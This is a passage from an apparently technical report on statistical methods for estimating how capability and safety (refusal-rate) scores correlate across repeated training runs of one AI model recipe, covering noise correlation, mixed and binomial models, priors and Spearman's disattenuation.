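The noise correlation depends on how the developer collects the scores, and is most likely to matter when both metrics come from the same transcripts. Suppose a test of an AI agent records whether the agent finished each task and whether it did anything forbidden. An attempt that happens to end early neither finishes the task nor does anything forbidden, so a replicate with many such attempts makes the model look safer but less capable. Luck can also move both scores in the same direction, for example if the agent notices a warning that helps it both finish the task and follow the rules.

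Li and Ni measured this kind of effect with two scores for how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. They compared images instead of models, and their replicates were training runs. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at +0.28. In a simulation with two seeds, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between the scores by 0.15, and one of 0.6 raised it by 0.29. In the running example, a noise correlation of 0.3 raises the estimated correlation by 0.18 with one replicate and by 0.08 with four. Li and Ni avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different training runs. The equivalent here would be to take a model's capability and safety scores from different replicates.

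A shared judge is another source of correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays on several criteria. The scores a model gave in a single response were correlated even after allowing for essay quality, a pattern known as a halo effect. Using a separate request for each criterion reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among the six cheaper models he tested. This was an exploratory result on essays, but a judge that rates helpfulness and harmlessness in one response could plausibly show the same effect.

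Giving each metric a different judge may not make the judges' errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models on the same items had an average correlation of 0.39, and the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

A judge's consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is not noise. If it raises both scores for the same runs, it becomes part of the run-level correlation.

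Metrics from separate evaluations usually have independent noise. If the developer runs a mathematics test and a refusal benchmark as separate jobs, the third replicate of one is no more related to the third replicate of the other than to the first. Their noise can be correlated when a change affects both jobs at once, such as an update to a judge they share. Sunkavalli tested five changes of judge version, which moved average scores by between 19 and 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

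*Mixed models for assessing correlation in the presence of replication* (Hamlett, Ryan and colleagues, 2003) covers both linked and unlinked replicates. Its unlinked example uses indoor and outdoor measurements of benzene in the air. When replicates are unlinked, the noise covariance is zero and the two metrics can have different numbers of replicates. The covariance of the run averages is then already an unbiased estimate of the run covariance, but the variances of the run averages still include noise.

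### Estimation from cross-products

For paired replicates, the method from the previous section extends directly to covariances. Mean squares become mean cross-products, with the two metrics' deviations multiplied together instead of each one squared:

- MCW, the mean cross-product within runs: for each replicate, multiply the capability score's distance from its run average by the safety score's distance from its own. Add up the products and divide by N(R − 1).
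- MCB, the mean cross-product between runs: R times the covariance of the N pairs of run averages.

As with the mean squares, the expected value of MCW is the noise covariance, and that of MCB is R times the run covariance plus the noise covariance. Solving for the run covariance and dividing by the estimated standard deviations gives

- run covariance = (MCB − MCW) ÷ R
- run-level correlation = run covariance ÷ (τ̂₁ × τ̂₂)

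In the running example with a noise correlation of +0.3, MCW averages 3.6 and MCB averages 4 × (−4.8) + 3.6 = −15.6. The run covariance is therefore (−15.6 − 3.6) ÷ 4 = −4.8. Dividing it by the product of the run standard deviations, 2 × 4, gives the correct correlation of −0.6.

The subtraction gives the same answer, in expectation, as averaging the covariance between capability and safety scores over all pairs of different replicates. For example, the capability score from replicate 1 and the safety score from replicate 2 share the run's effects but no noise, so their covariance across runs estimates the run covariance.

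With real data, the estimated correlation can fall outside the range from −1 to 1 or be undefined. Suppose the between-run mean squares were 16 for capability and 70 for safety, instead of the expected 20 and 100, MCB was −20, and the within-run values were exactly as expected. The estimated run variances would be 3 and 8.5 and the covariance −5.9, giving an estimated correlation of −1.17. If either estimated variance is negative, which happens roughly one time in ten in the running example, the correlation estimate is undefined. Li and Ni simulated an estimator of this type with reliabilities of 0.2 and at most 50 units, and it was undefined or out of range in 48% to 68% of trials.

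If the noise is independent and only one metric has repeats, the model can still correct for the noise in that metric. *The behaviour–performance continuum*, a review of how animals' behaviour relates to physical abilities such as speed, discusses studies with many observations of each animal's behaviour but only one performance test. The model can separate out the noise in behaviour but has to treat all the variation in performance as real. The same would apply to AI developers who run an expensive capability test only once per model. In the running example, the estimated correlation would be −4.8 ÷ √(8 × 16), or about −0.42. That is closer to −0.6 than the −0.24 from single scores on both metrics, but capability noise still weakens it.

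### Restricted maximum likelihood

Most statistical software fits the joint model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). REML assumes normal distributions and finds the two covariance matrices that make the data most probable, after removing the part of the data that depends on the recipe's averages. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not remove that part and treats the estimated averages as exact, so it underestimates the variance between runs. With the mean squares at their expected values, it would estimate the run variance for safety as 12.9 instead of 16.

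If every run has the same number of paired replicates, REML and the cross-product method give identical estimates as long as those estimates form a valid covariance matrix. REML can also use data with missing scores or unequal numbers of replicates. It only allows valid covariance matrices, so it would turn the correlation estimate of −1.17 into exactly −1. A fitted correlation of exactly 1 or −1, or a run variance of zero, usually means the data contain too little information. Bayesian priors can keep the estimates away from these extremes.

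The model takes four lines of code in the R package nlme. The data need one row per score, so the running example has 64 rows, with the capability score before the safety score in each replicate.

```
lme(score ~ metric - 1,
    random      = ~ metric - 1 | run,
    correlation = corSymm(form = ~ 1 | run/replicate),
    weights     = varIdent(form = ~ 1 | metric))
```

The first line gives each metric its own average, and the second fits T. The last two lines fit S, one for the noise correlation and one for the separate noise variances. If the replicates are unlinked, the analyst leaves out the noise correlation line.

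The results can be unstable when there are few subjects. In *Approaches to Estimate Between- and Within-Subject Correlation Coefficients in Longitudinal Repeated-Measures Studies*, Cooper, Sulkowski and colleagues fitted the model to repeated blood samples from 23 infants and children on a heart–lung machine. The correlation between free haemoglobin and nitric oxide consumption was 0.22 between patients and 0.41 within them. When they instead assumed that samples taken close together were more alike, the estimated variance of nitric oxide consumption between patients fell to zero. This left the correlation between patients undefined, while the correlation within patients was 0.52. Adding a third variable to the model changed the correlation between patients to −0.08.

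Roy's *Estimating correlation coefficient between two variables with repeated observations* studies this dependence on the assumed time pattern and describes how to choose a pattern. An analyst of AI evaluations need not choose one if the replicates are exchangeable, because their order then carries no information.

Cooper and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which regresses one variable on each patient's average of the other. For a second pair of variables, it gave a between-patient correlation of 0.79 with a p-value below 0.0001, while the joint model gave 0.88 with a p-value of 0.06. The regression overstated the certainty of its estimate because it treated each patient's average as exact. Regressing refusal rates on each run's average capability score would have the same flaw.

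### Choosing the right correlation from the output

Even a correctly fitted model can lead to the wrong answer, because much of the medical literature uses it to estimate a different correlation. *Serum AZD7442 (tixagevimab–cilgavimab) concentrations and in vitro IC50 values*, a study of a COVID-19 antibody treatment, uses Hamlett's model to compare two laboratory tests. It estimates the correlation between two single measurements taken at the same visit by adding the covariance between patients to the covariance within them, then dividing by the total standard deviations. This correlation makes sense for judging how closely two tests agree on one occasion, but in the running example it would be −0.24 or −0.06, the same as the observed correlation from one replicate.

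Shan, Zhang and Jiang (2020), in *Correlation Coefficients for a Study with Repeated Measures*, use simulations to compare seven estimates of the correlation at a single visit, and they recommend a mixed model. They find that correlating patients' averages often gives too high a value for that target. In one of their settings, however, the single-visit correlation is 0.5 and the correlation between patients' long-run values is 0.6, so a higher value would be correct for a question about patients. Training runs correspond to patients here, so developers should take the run-level correlation from the random-effects matrix, T, and not from the total covariance.

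No published study appears to have fitted this model to a safety and a capability metric over several training runs of one recipe. In the nearest work, Fraser and colleagues trained five seeds per combination but tracked only harmfulness across them, and Reveron-Fonseca separated seed effects from evaluation noise with 30 seeds per architecture but had no safety metric. Reveron-Fonseca obtained intervals for the variance components by resampling whole seeds 1,000 times. The same procedure would work for a run-level correlation if the analyst kept each run's replicates and both metrics together.

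### Repeated measures correlation

A popular method with a similar name answers another question. The repeated measures correlation describes whether two measures rise and fall together within the same subject. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, calculate it by fitting parallel lines to the data, one per subject, with a shared slope. For the joint model, the same calculation gives

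repeated measures correlation = MCW ÷ √(MSW₁ × MSW₂)

where MSW₁ and MSW₂ are the within-run mean squares for capability and safety. With paired replicates, this is an estimate of the noise correlation. In the running example it would be 3.6 ÷ √(4 × 36) = +0.3, while the run-level correlation is −0.6. A developer who used it to look for a trade-off would conclude that capability and safety go together.

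Bland and Altman's data consist of 47 pairs of measurements from eight subjects, recording acidity in body tissue (intramural pH) and carbon dioxide in the blood. Within subjects, the correlation was −0.51, so pH fell as carbon dioxide rose. In their second note, they correlate the subjects' averages and get 0.09, which gives no sign that subjects with high pH also have high carbon dioxide. This is an observed correlation, since the averages still contain noise. If subjects have different numbers of measurements, an analyst can weight the averages by those numbers, which here gives 0.08. Pooling all 47 pairs gives −0.07, which measures neither the within-subject nor the between-subject correlation.

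The two correlations can also have opposite signs in real data. Bakdash and Marusich reanalysed a visual search experiment in which 11 people each completed four blocks of trials. Reaction time and accuracy correlated at −0.41 within people and +0.59 across people's averages, though the interval for the second figure just included zero.

The within-subject method appeals to researchers because it has much more statistical power. It has N(R − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, or 23 in the running example, compared with 6 for a correlation of the eight run averages. The threshold for significance at the 5% level therefore falls from a correlation of 0.71 to about 0.40, and with 400 replicates per run it would fall to 0.035. But the extra precision applies only to the noise correlation, and a developer could get it by adding replicates, without training another model. The repeated measures correlation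 is still useful for checking whether two metrics share noise.

Correlating two metrics across checkpoints of a single training run measures whether they change together as training continues. *Safety for Whom?* reports correlations of this kind between the rate of unsafe answers and the refusal rate, calculated within each run over its training epochs and then averaged across runs. Two metrics could change together within every run even if their final values were uncorrelated across runs.

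### More than two metrics

If a developer has m safety and capability metrics, T and S each contain m variances and m(m − 1)/2 correlations. That is 10 correlations for five metrics, 45 for 10 and 190 for 20. If none of the 45 run-level correlations among 10 metrics were real and the noise was independent, about two would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. With only eight runs, the run averages of 10 metrics can vary in at most seven independent directions, so some linear combinations of the metrics will look perfectly constant across runs.

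A factor structure reduces the number of quantities to estimate by assuming that a few hidden variables, called factors, explain the correlations. With one factor, each metric has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between the run effects of metrics a and b is then

ρ(a, b) = λₐ × λ_b

Ten metrics need 10 loadings instead of 45 correlations. Suppose the factor is a run's general willingness to comply with requests. If capability has a loading of 0.8 and refusal of harmful requests has a loading of −0.75, their correlation is the product of the loadings, −0.6, as in the running example. An over-refusal metric with a loading of −0.9 would then correlate at −0.72 with capability and about +0.68 with refusal of harmful requests.

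Two metrics aren't enough to determine the loadings, because many pairs of numbers multiply to the correlation of −0.6. Three metrics have three correlations and three loadings, so the factor structure doesn't reduce the number of parameters and usually fits exactly. With four or more metrics, the structure may not fit the data. For example, ρ(1,2) × ρ(3,4) should equal ρ(1,3) × ρ(2,4), because both are the product of all four loadings. Sampling error with eight runs would make this a weak test. The noise matrix is easier to estimate, because it has 24 degrees of freedom instead of 7 and the analyst can set its covariances to zero for metrics from separate evaluations.

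One factor may not be enough even for capability benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits a one-factor model to the six benchmarks on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The model fit poorly until the authors added five extra correlations between particular benchmarks, which made the fit acceptable. With six loadings, that makes 11 quantities to explain 15 correlations, so the model is only slightly simpler than the correlations themselves. Some of the additions made sense, such as one between a mathematics test and an instruction-following test that both need technical notation like LaTeX. The authors were puzzled by another, between a science test (GPQA) and a reasoning test (MuSR). Because they chose the additions by looking at the fit, some may not reappear in new data. The leaderboard also compares different models, which vary far more in overall ability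 than repeated runs do, so developers can't assume that the same loadings apply to runs of one recipe.

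## Fitting the model to pass/fail scores from few runs

The joint model has so far treated scores as continuous numbers with normally distributed noise. Most capability and refusal scores are actually the number of items a model passed divided by the number it attempted. The difference hardly matters for a long test with a pass rate near 50%, but the normal model is a poor approximation near 0% or 100%. If a recipe averaged a 98% refusal rate and its run effects had a standard deviation of 4 points, a normal model would put the refusal rate above 100% in 31% of runs. The noise also depends on the average score. With 200 independent prompts that all have the same chance of a refusal, the standard deviation of one replicate is 2.8 points at 80% but only 1.0 at 98%.

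### The binomial model with paired run effects

Let x be the number of items, out of Q, that run i passes in replicate j on metric m. For safety, a pass is a refusal. The model is

xᵢⱼₘ ~ Binomial(Qₘ, pᵢⱼₘ)

logit(pᵢⱼₘ) = αₘ + vᵢₘ + wᵢⱼₘ

The logit of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It has no upper or lower limit, so no run effect can push a refusal rate above 100%. The recipe's average on this scale is αₘ. Each run has two effects, vᵢ₁ and vᵢ₂, which follow a bivariate normal distribution with a covariance matrix like T in the joint model.

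In the running example, a standard deviation of 4 points around 80% is about 0.25 on the logit scale. A run one standard deviation above average refuses 83.7% of harmful requests, and a run one below refuses 75.7%. With an average of 98%, the same standard deviation on the logit scale gives 98.4% and 97.4%.

The last term, wᵢⱼₘ, shifts a whole replicate up or down, as a change of judge might. The running example needs it for safety if the benchmark has 200 prompts, because independent answers could produce noise of at most 2.8 points and the example has 6. Capability doesn't need it, since 600 independent questions with a 60% pass rate would produce the example's 2 points. The R package brms can fit the model, here with one row per replicate:

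```
brm(bf(correct | trials(600) ~ 1 + (1 |r| run) + (1 |s| run:replicate)) +
    bf(refused | trials(200) ~ 1 + (1 |r| run) + (1 |s| run:replicate)) +
    set_rescor(FALSE),
    family = binomial(), prior = prior(lkj(2), class = cor), data = d)
```

The software uses the shared label r to estimate a correlation between the two run effects, and s to estimate one between the replicate shifts. If both metrics come from the same transcripts, the binomial counts are themselves correlated, so the analyst should instead model the number of transcripts in each of the four combinations of pass and fail.

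This model estimates the run-level correlation between logits, which can differ from the correlation between percentages. In the running example both are −0.60 to two decimals, because the logit is nearly a straight line over such a narrow range. If the typical refusal rate were 99% and the logits had a standard deviation of 1, a few runs would have much lower refusal rates than the rest, and a correlation of −0.6 between logits would become about −0.48 between percentages. The ranking of the runs is the same on both scales. An analyst should say which scale a correlation uses, and convert back to percentages before calculating how many points of safety they would lose by choosing a particular run.

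### Replicate noise and item-sampling error

The binomial formula for the standard deviation of a score, √(p(1 − p)/Q), often overstates replicate noise. Suppose a model always refuses 160 of 200 prompts and refuses each of the other 40 half the time. Its average refusal rate is 90%, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. But only the other 40 prompts add noise. Each contributes a variance of 0.25 to the number of refusals, for a total of 10. The number of refusals therefore has a standard deviation of 3.2, which is 1.6 percentage points of the refusal rate.

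The formula gives a larger number because it answers a different question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of an answer into prediction variance, from generating different answers to the same question, and data variance, from drawing different questions. These correspond to replicate noise and item-sampling error. For the 200 prompts:

| Source | Variance of one answer | Standard deviation of the score |
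|---|---|---|
| Replicate noise | 0.05 | 1.6 points |
| Item-sampling error | 0.04 | 1.4 points |
| Total | 0.09 | 2.1 points |

The total variance from the binomial formula describes how much the score would vary if every evaluation used 200 new prompts. When all runs answer the same prompts, using this total as the replicate noise underestimates the variance between runs. If the run effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, averages of four replicates would have a variance of about 1.6. Subtracting the 1.1 that the binomial formula gives for noise would leave an estimated run variance of 0.5 instead of 1.

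Wang finds that when two language models answer the same questions, replicate noise is usually larger than item-sampling noise, because similar models find the same questions hard. The standard error from replicate noise was about twice that from item sampling on a 500-problem mathematics test, and about six times as large for two models trained from one checkpoint and tested on software tasks. Runs of one recipe are also similar models, so extra replicates should often be useful. Wang allows training seeds to count as another source of prediction noise, but in this report's model they produce run effects.

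### Refusals that flip

In measurements of real models, as in the 160/40 example, most prompts always get the same decision and a minority account for nearly all the noise. *The Instability of Safety* covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each given 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Copyright requests were the least stable. For 89% of them, the most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. No self-harm request was that unstable, though there were only 15. The judge caused some of the label changes, including at least 9 of the 81 that one model showed at temperature 0.

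Newer models show the same pattern. In *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will produce rhetorical fallacies, GPT-5.5 responded five times to each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt. It always refused 48.4% of the combinations, never refused 44.1%, and sometimes refused the other 7.5%. These counts imply replicate noise roughly a quarter of what the binomial formula would give.

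A flip rate is a poor substitute for a variance because it rises with the number of samples. A prompt that a model refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance of showing a flip in 5 samples and a 64% chance in 20.

Lowering the temperature to remove the noise can make matters worse. Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's guidance, because the variance may move elsewhere. Suppose that at temperature 0 each run gave a fixed answer to each of the 40 uncertain prompts, and that which answer it gave depended on chance during training. The replicates of a run would then be identical, but scores would still differ between runs by the same 1.6 points. The measured reliability would be 1, and the developer would mistake these chance differences for real differences in how readily the runs refuse.

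### The beta-binomial alternative

In a beta-binomial model, each prompt has its own probability of refusal, drawn from a beta distribution. This distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and can concentrate near both ends. Given a prompt's probability, its number of refusals is binomial.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a version in which each prompt has its own beta prior. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the language model refuses r times out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). They applied this to GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts and found that it refused most of them more than 95% of the time. However, they estimated a 0.9 probability that at least one prompt had a refusal rate below 2%. The average refusal rate would hide such a prompt. Their statistical model covers the uncertainty from repeated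 sampling on fixed prompts, but not the variation across new prompts or new training runs.

Analysts can also apply the beta-binomial to whole replicates, where it replaces the wᵢⱼₘ term. The variance of a score is then

p(1 − p)/Q × [1 + (Q − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between two answers in the same replicate. For 200 prompts, an r of only 0.018 is enough to raise the noise at 80% from 2.8 points to the running example's 6. This form can only add noise to the binomial. It is no help in the 160/40 example, where the binomial already assumes too much, and the analyst has to model the prompts individually. In either form, the logit of the average probability can still contain the paired run effects, so the model still estimates a run-level correlation.

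### Partial pooling

Hierarchical models estimate each run's long-run score by partial pooling, which pulls the measured score towards the recipe's average. In the normal model,

estimate = recipe average + reliability × (measured score − recipe average)

If a run has a refusal rate of 84%, the recipe averages 90% and the reliability is 0.64, the estimate is 90 + 0.64 × (−6), or 86.2%. A run with a low score probably had some bad luck, so its long-run rate is likely to be closer to the average. With the running example's run standard deviation of 4 points, the uncertainty falls from 3 points for the measured score to 2.4 for the pooled estimate. This assumes the runs are exchangeable. If the developer knows that one run had a hardware fault, there is less reason to pull its score towards the others.

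The joint model also uses the run's score on the other metric. If the run is 3 points above average on capability, its estimated refusal rate falls to 85.4%, because the run-level correlation between the two metrics is negative.

Correlating the pooled estimates does not recover the run-level correlation, which is −0.6 in the running example. If the analyst pools each metric separately and every run has the same number of replicates, all the scores on a metric shrink by the same factor, so the correlation stays at its observed value of −0.43. Pooling the metrics jointly gives −0.73, which is too strong because the assumed correlation feeds into each estimate.

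### Why few runs give correlations of −1 or +1

Subtracting the noise can leave an impossible covariance matrix, such as the one that gave a correlation of −1.17 in the previous section. REML can then return a correlation of exactly −1 or +1. This happens often when there are few runs. Riley, Abrams and colleagues (2007) found this in *Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis and the estimation of between-study correlation* for medical studies, which correspond to training runs here.

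Their simulations had noise about as large as the real differences between studies:

| Studies | True correlation | Estimates of exactly −1 | Estimates of exactly +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10.3% | 60.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0% | 25.2% |

With five studies and no true correlation, more than half of the estimates were perfect correlations. Even when the true correlation was +0.8, one estimate in ten was −1, so the sign was unreliable too.

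Plotting the likelihood against the correlation is a better check on an estimate of −1 or 1 than removing one run at a time, which does not show whether the estimate results from having too few runs. Riley and colleagues plotted the likelihood for ten studies of a bladder cancer marker, where the estimated correlation was −1. The likelihood rose only gradually towards −1, so many other values fitted nearly as well. *Accuracy of CSF tap test and lumbar infusion test*, a meta-analysis of two tests that doctors use before brain shunt surgery, instead left out one study at a time. Its estimated correlation for the tap test stayed at −1.00 whichever study was removed. The paper attributes this to the small number of studies and warns against reading it as a real relationship.

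Replacing the normal distribution with the binomial does not solve this problem. Riley and colleagues found that the binomial model estimated the average proportions better, but it sometimes failed to converge because the correlation was so hard to estimate.

### Priors on the correlation

A Bayesian analysis avoids estimates of exactly −1 or +1 by combining the data with a prior distribution for the correlation. The usual choice is the LKJ prior, which takes its name from Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. For two metrics, its density is proportional to

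(1 − ρ²)^(η − 1)

With η = 1, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Larger values of η make correlations near zero more likely, and values below 1 make correlations near −1 and 1 more likely.

To test the sensitivity to η, the analyst fits the same data with several values and compares the answers to the question that matters. Suppose eight runs with four replicates each gave an observed correlation of −0.43, which is what the running example leads us to expect with independent noise. Suppose also that the developer will accept a loss of up to 2 points of refusal rate from releasing the run with the highest capability score. By the formula in the previous section, the expected loss exceeds 2 points when the run-level correlation is below about −0.39. The table treats the variance components as known and uses an approximate likelihood for the correlation:

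| η | 95% range of the prior | Mean estimate | 95% interval | Probability of losing more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 to 0.95 | −0.37 | −0.95 to 0.51 | 53% |
| 2 | −0.81 to 0.81 | −0.26 | −0.84 to 0.47 | 39% |
| 4 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.68 to 0.41 | 23% |

With the same data, an excessive loss is more likely than not under the η = 1 prior and fairly unlikely under the η = 4 prior, so eight runs are too few to answer this developer's question. Uncertainty about the variance components would widen the intervals. With 50 runs and the same observed correlation, the mean estimate would be −0.57 with η = 1 and −0.46 with η = 4, and the chance of a positive correlation would be below 1% under either prior.

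*Tipping point analysis for the between-arm correlation in an arm-based evidence synthesis* takes a related approach for medical trials with a yes/no outcome. It tests how far the conclusions depend on the correlation between the event rates in the two treatment groups. Here the tipping point is −0.39, and reporting it lets readers judge for themselves which correlations are plausible.

Strong priors can also decide a comparison of averages. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulates two models that tie on two large tasks. On a small task of 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. Resampling the test questions gives an interval for the difference that includes zero. The paper's Bayesian model correctly identifies B as better, but its prior is worth about 4,000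 questions per model and already puts B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at 50%. The result shows that good prior knowledge can help, but the data contributed little to the conclusion.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates a new data set from each draw, and compares the simulated data with the real data on some feature that the model might get wrong. In the 160/40 example, a useful feature is how many times the model refused each prompt in four replicates:

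| Refusals out of 4 | Prompts in the real data (expected) | Same probability for every prompt | Beta-binomial across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162.5 | 131.2 | 158.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 58.3 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Both models have the correct average of 90%. The model with a single probability predicts far too many prompts with three refusals and almost none with fewer than two, so it fails the check. The beta-binomial, which matches the real data's mean and variance across prompts, comes much closer.

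There is less data for checking the distribution of the run effects. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 training runs for each combination of method and amount of training data, each on a different sample of the data. Its checks supported a normal distribution for the main metric. Another metric had heavier tails because training occasionally failed, so the paper treated the normal distribution as an approximation and tested how much the approximation mattered. If one run in twenty failed badly, a developer with eight runs could easily see no failures, and the check would pass.

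### HiBayES

HiBayES, the AI Security Institute's 2025 framework, puts many of these methods into one software package. Its hierarchy nests repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains, and includes several language models that all take the same tests. It has no level for training runs, and the models in its examples are different products, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst could add a level for runs, but the paper leaves estimating correlations between tasks to future work.

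The Institute presents HiBayES as reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas it puts the minimum for t-tests at about 20 to 30 per group. HiBayES can use less data because partial pooling lets a group with few observations borrow information from the others. The paper's example of scarce data is GAIA, a test of AI assistants, which has only 10 repeats per task but 165 tasks and 11,650 observations in total. With eight training runs, the groups themselves are scarce, so there is little to borrow from. The GAIA example still supports using a beta-binomial model. The AI models solved most tasks either every time or never, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one.

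HiBayES's advantage over t-tests is smaller than the paper suggests. When two models were compared on four benchmarks, both methods found GPT-4o ahead on the same two benchmarks. An ordinary two-sample t-test does not need equal numbers of coding and reasoning questions, so the paper's objection on this point applies only to the paired t-test. The stronger argument for HiBayES is that it handles several levels at once without averaging the data first.

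Two of its conventions would be risky with few runs. It treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the other, so a model with a very uncertain estimate can count as equivalent to almost any other. Several of its examples use a prior that puts 95% probability on group standard deviations below 0.2 on the logit scale. The safety run effects in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a developer who copied this prior would probably underestimate them.

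### Clustered standard errors

For some questions, a developer does not need a hierarchical model. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related rows without a link function or priors. If s is a score and s̄ the average of all n scores, then

clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores s and s′ in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller's clusters are groups of related questions. The adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, by 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and by only 1.10 on another reading test.

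The same formula works with training runs as the clusters. For safety in the running example, it gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the recipe's average, close to the true 1.8 and well above the naive 1.3. But the method relies on many clusters. With eight runs, the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors would be about a fifth narrower than it should be.

Clustered standard errors are a reasonable choice for comparing the average refusal rates of two recipes if each recipe has enough runs. The hierarchical model, with its assumptions about distributions and priors, is needed to estimate how much the runs differ, the long-run score of a particular run, or how capability and safety are related across runs.

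## Correcting a correlation for evaluation noise, and how many runs it takes

An analyst who has only the run averages and their reliabilities can estimate the run-level correlation without fitting a hierarchical model. The method, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is called disattenuation because it reverses attenuation, the shrinkage towards zero that noise causes in a correlation.

### Spearman's correction

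If the noise in the two metrics is independent, the earlier formula for the observed correlation reduces to

observed correlation = ρᵤ × √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Dividing by the square root recovers the run-level correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(rel₁ × rel₂)

In the running example, four replicates give reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.64 for the two metrics. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.43 by the square root of their product, 0.716, gives a corrected correlation of −0.6.

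The reliabilities must be for the same number of replicates as the correlation. Correcting the correlation of four-replicate averages using the reliabilities of single scores, 0.50 and 0.31, would give an impossible correlation of −1.09.

Chang and colleagues used the correction in their jailbreak study. For each pair of models, they correlated how often the two models failed to refuse each prompt. To estimate each model's reliability, they split its 20 responses per prompt into odd- and even-numbered halves, correlated the halves across prompts, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to convert the result from 10 responses to 20. The correction suits these data well because they sampled each model's responses separately, which makes the noise independent, and because thousands of prompts give much more precise reliabilities than eight training runs do.

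### Correlated noise and the joint model

If the noise is correlated, Spearman's correction gives the wrong answer. With a noise correlation of +0.3, the observed correlation in the running example is −0.35, and dividing by 0.716 gives only −0.49. In general, when the reliabilities are known,

corrected correlation = ρᵤ + ρₑσ₁σ₂ ÷ (R × τ₁τ₂)

With four replicates, the last term is 3.6 ÷ 32, or about 0.11. It halves whenever the number of replicates doubles, so the corrected correlation would be −0.15 with one replicate and −0.57 with 16. The formula also closely reproduces the inflation in Li and Ni's simulation, described earlier.

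Division only rescales a correlation, so it can't remove anything that noise has added. With one replicate and a noise correlation of +0.4, the observed correlation is zero, so the corrected one is also zero. Li and Ni give a more extreme example with simulated objects that tend to keep moving in the same direction. An error in one recorded position makes the step before it too long and the step after it too short, or the reverse, so the objects seem to keep turning back. When they correlated consecutive steps from one noisy recording, the result missed the true value by 0.44 on average. When they paired each step with the next step from a second, independent recording and applied Spearman's correction, the average error fell to 0.0007.

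The joint model solves the problem by estimating the noise covariance from paired replicates. Written with the mean squares and cross-products from the section on the joint model, the two estimates are almost the same:

- Spearman's correction: MCB ÷ √[(MSB₁ − MSW₁) × (MSB₂ − MSW₂)]
- Joint model: (MCB − MCW) ÷ √[(MSB₁ − MSW₁) × (MSB₂ − MSW₂)]

Spearman's correction is the joint estimate with the noise covariance set to zero. Setting it to zero accounts for the whole difference between −0.49 and −0.6 in the running example.

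Estimating the noise covariance reduces precision very little. With eight runs and normally distributed scores, sampling error in MCB moves the estimate by about 0.56 (one standard deviation), while sampling error in MCW moves it by only 0.08. An analyst with paired replicates should therefore use the joint model even if the noise is probably independent. If the two metrics come from separate evaluations, the replicates aren't paired and MCW can't be calculated, so the analyst should use Spearman's correction.

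### Impossible correlations in 70 of 100 classes

Both formulas divide by an estimated quantity that can come out close to zero. Li and Ni studied this problem in October 2026, using the two image-difficulty scores mentioned earlier. EL2N is the size of the classifier's error on an image early in training. Dynamic uncertainty is how much the classifier's probability for the right answer fluctuates from epoch to epoch. They scored the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with about 500 images in each of 100 classes.

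Because their units are images, a second run gives another measurement of all 50,000. In the running example, the units are training runs, so a developer has to train again to add a single data point.

Li and Ni averaged each score over two training runs, correlated the two scores within each class, and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was about 24,000, mostly because they set a minimum of one billionth on the product of the two reliabilities to avoid taking the square root of a negative number.

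Low reliability probably explains only some of the 70. In 97 classes, both scores passed a loose significance test for real differences between images. Another cause is that both scores came from the same training runs, so their errors correlate at +0.28 and raise the corrected value. The true correlation also seems close to 1. When Li and Ni took the two scores from different training runs and used all 50,000 images, the observed correlation was 0.64. Spearman's formula corrected such correlations to between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how they assigned the four training runs. If the correlation within classes is similar, ordinary sampling error would be enough to push many estimates past 1.

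### An infinite mean squared error

Li and Ni also prove that the corrected correlation has an infinite mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth), even when the formula is defined because both estimated reliabilities are positive. The argument has three steps:

1. An estimated reliability can land just above zero. For any narrow interval there, the probability of landing in it is at least proportional to the interval's width.
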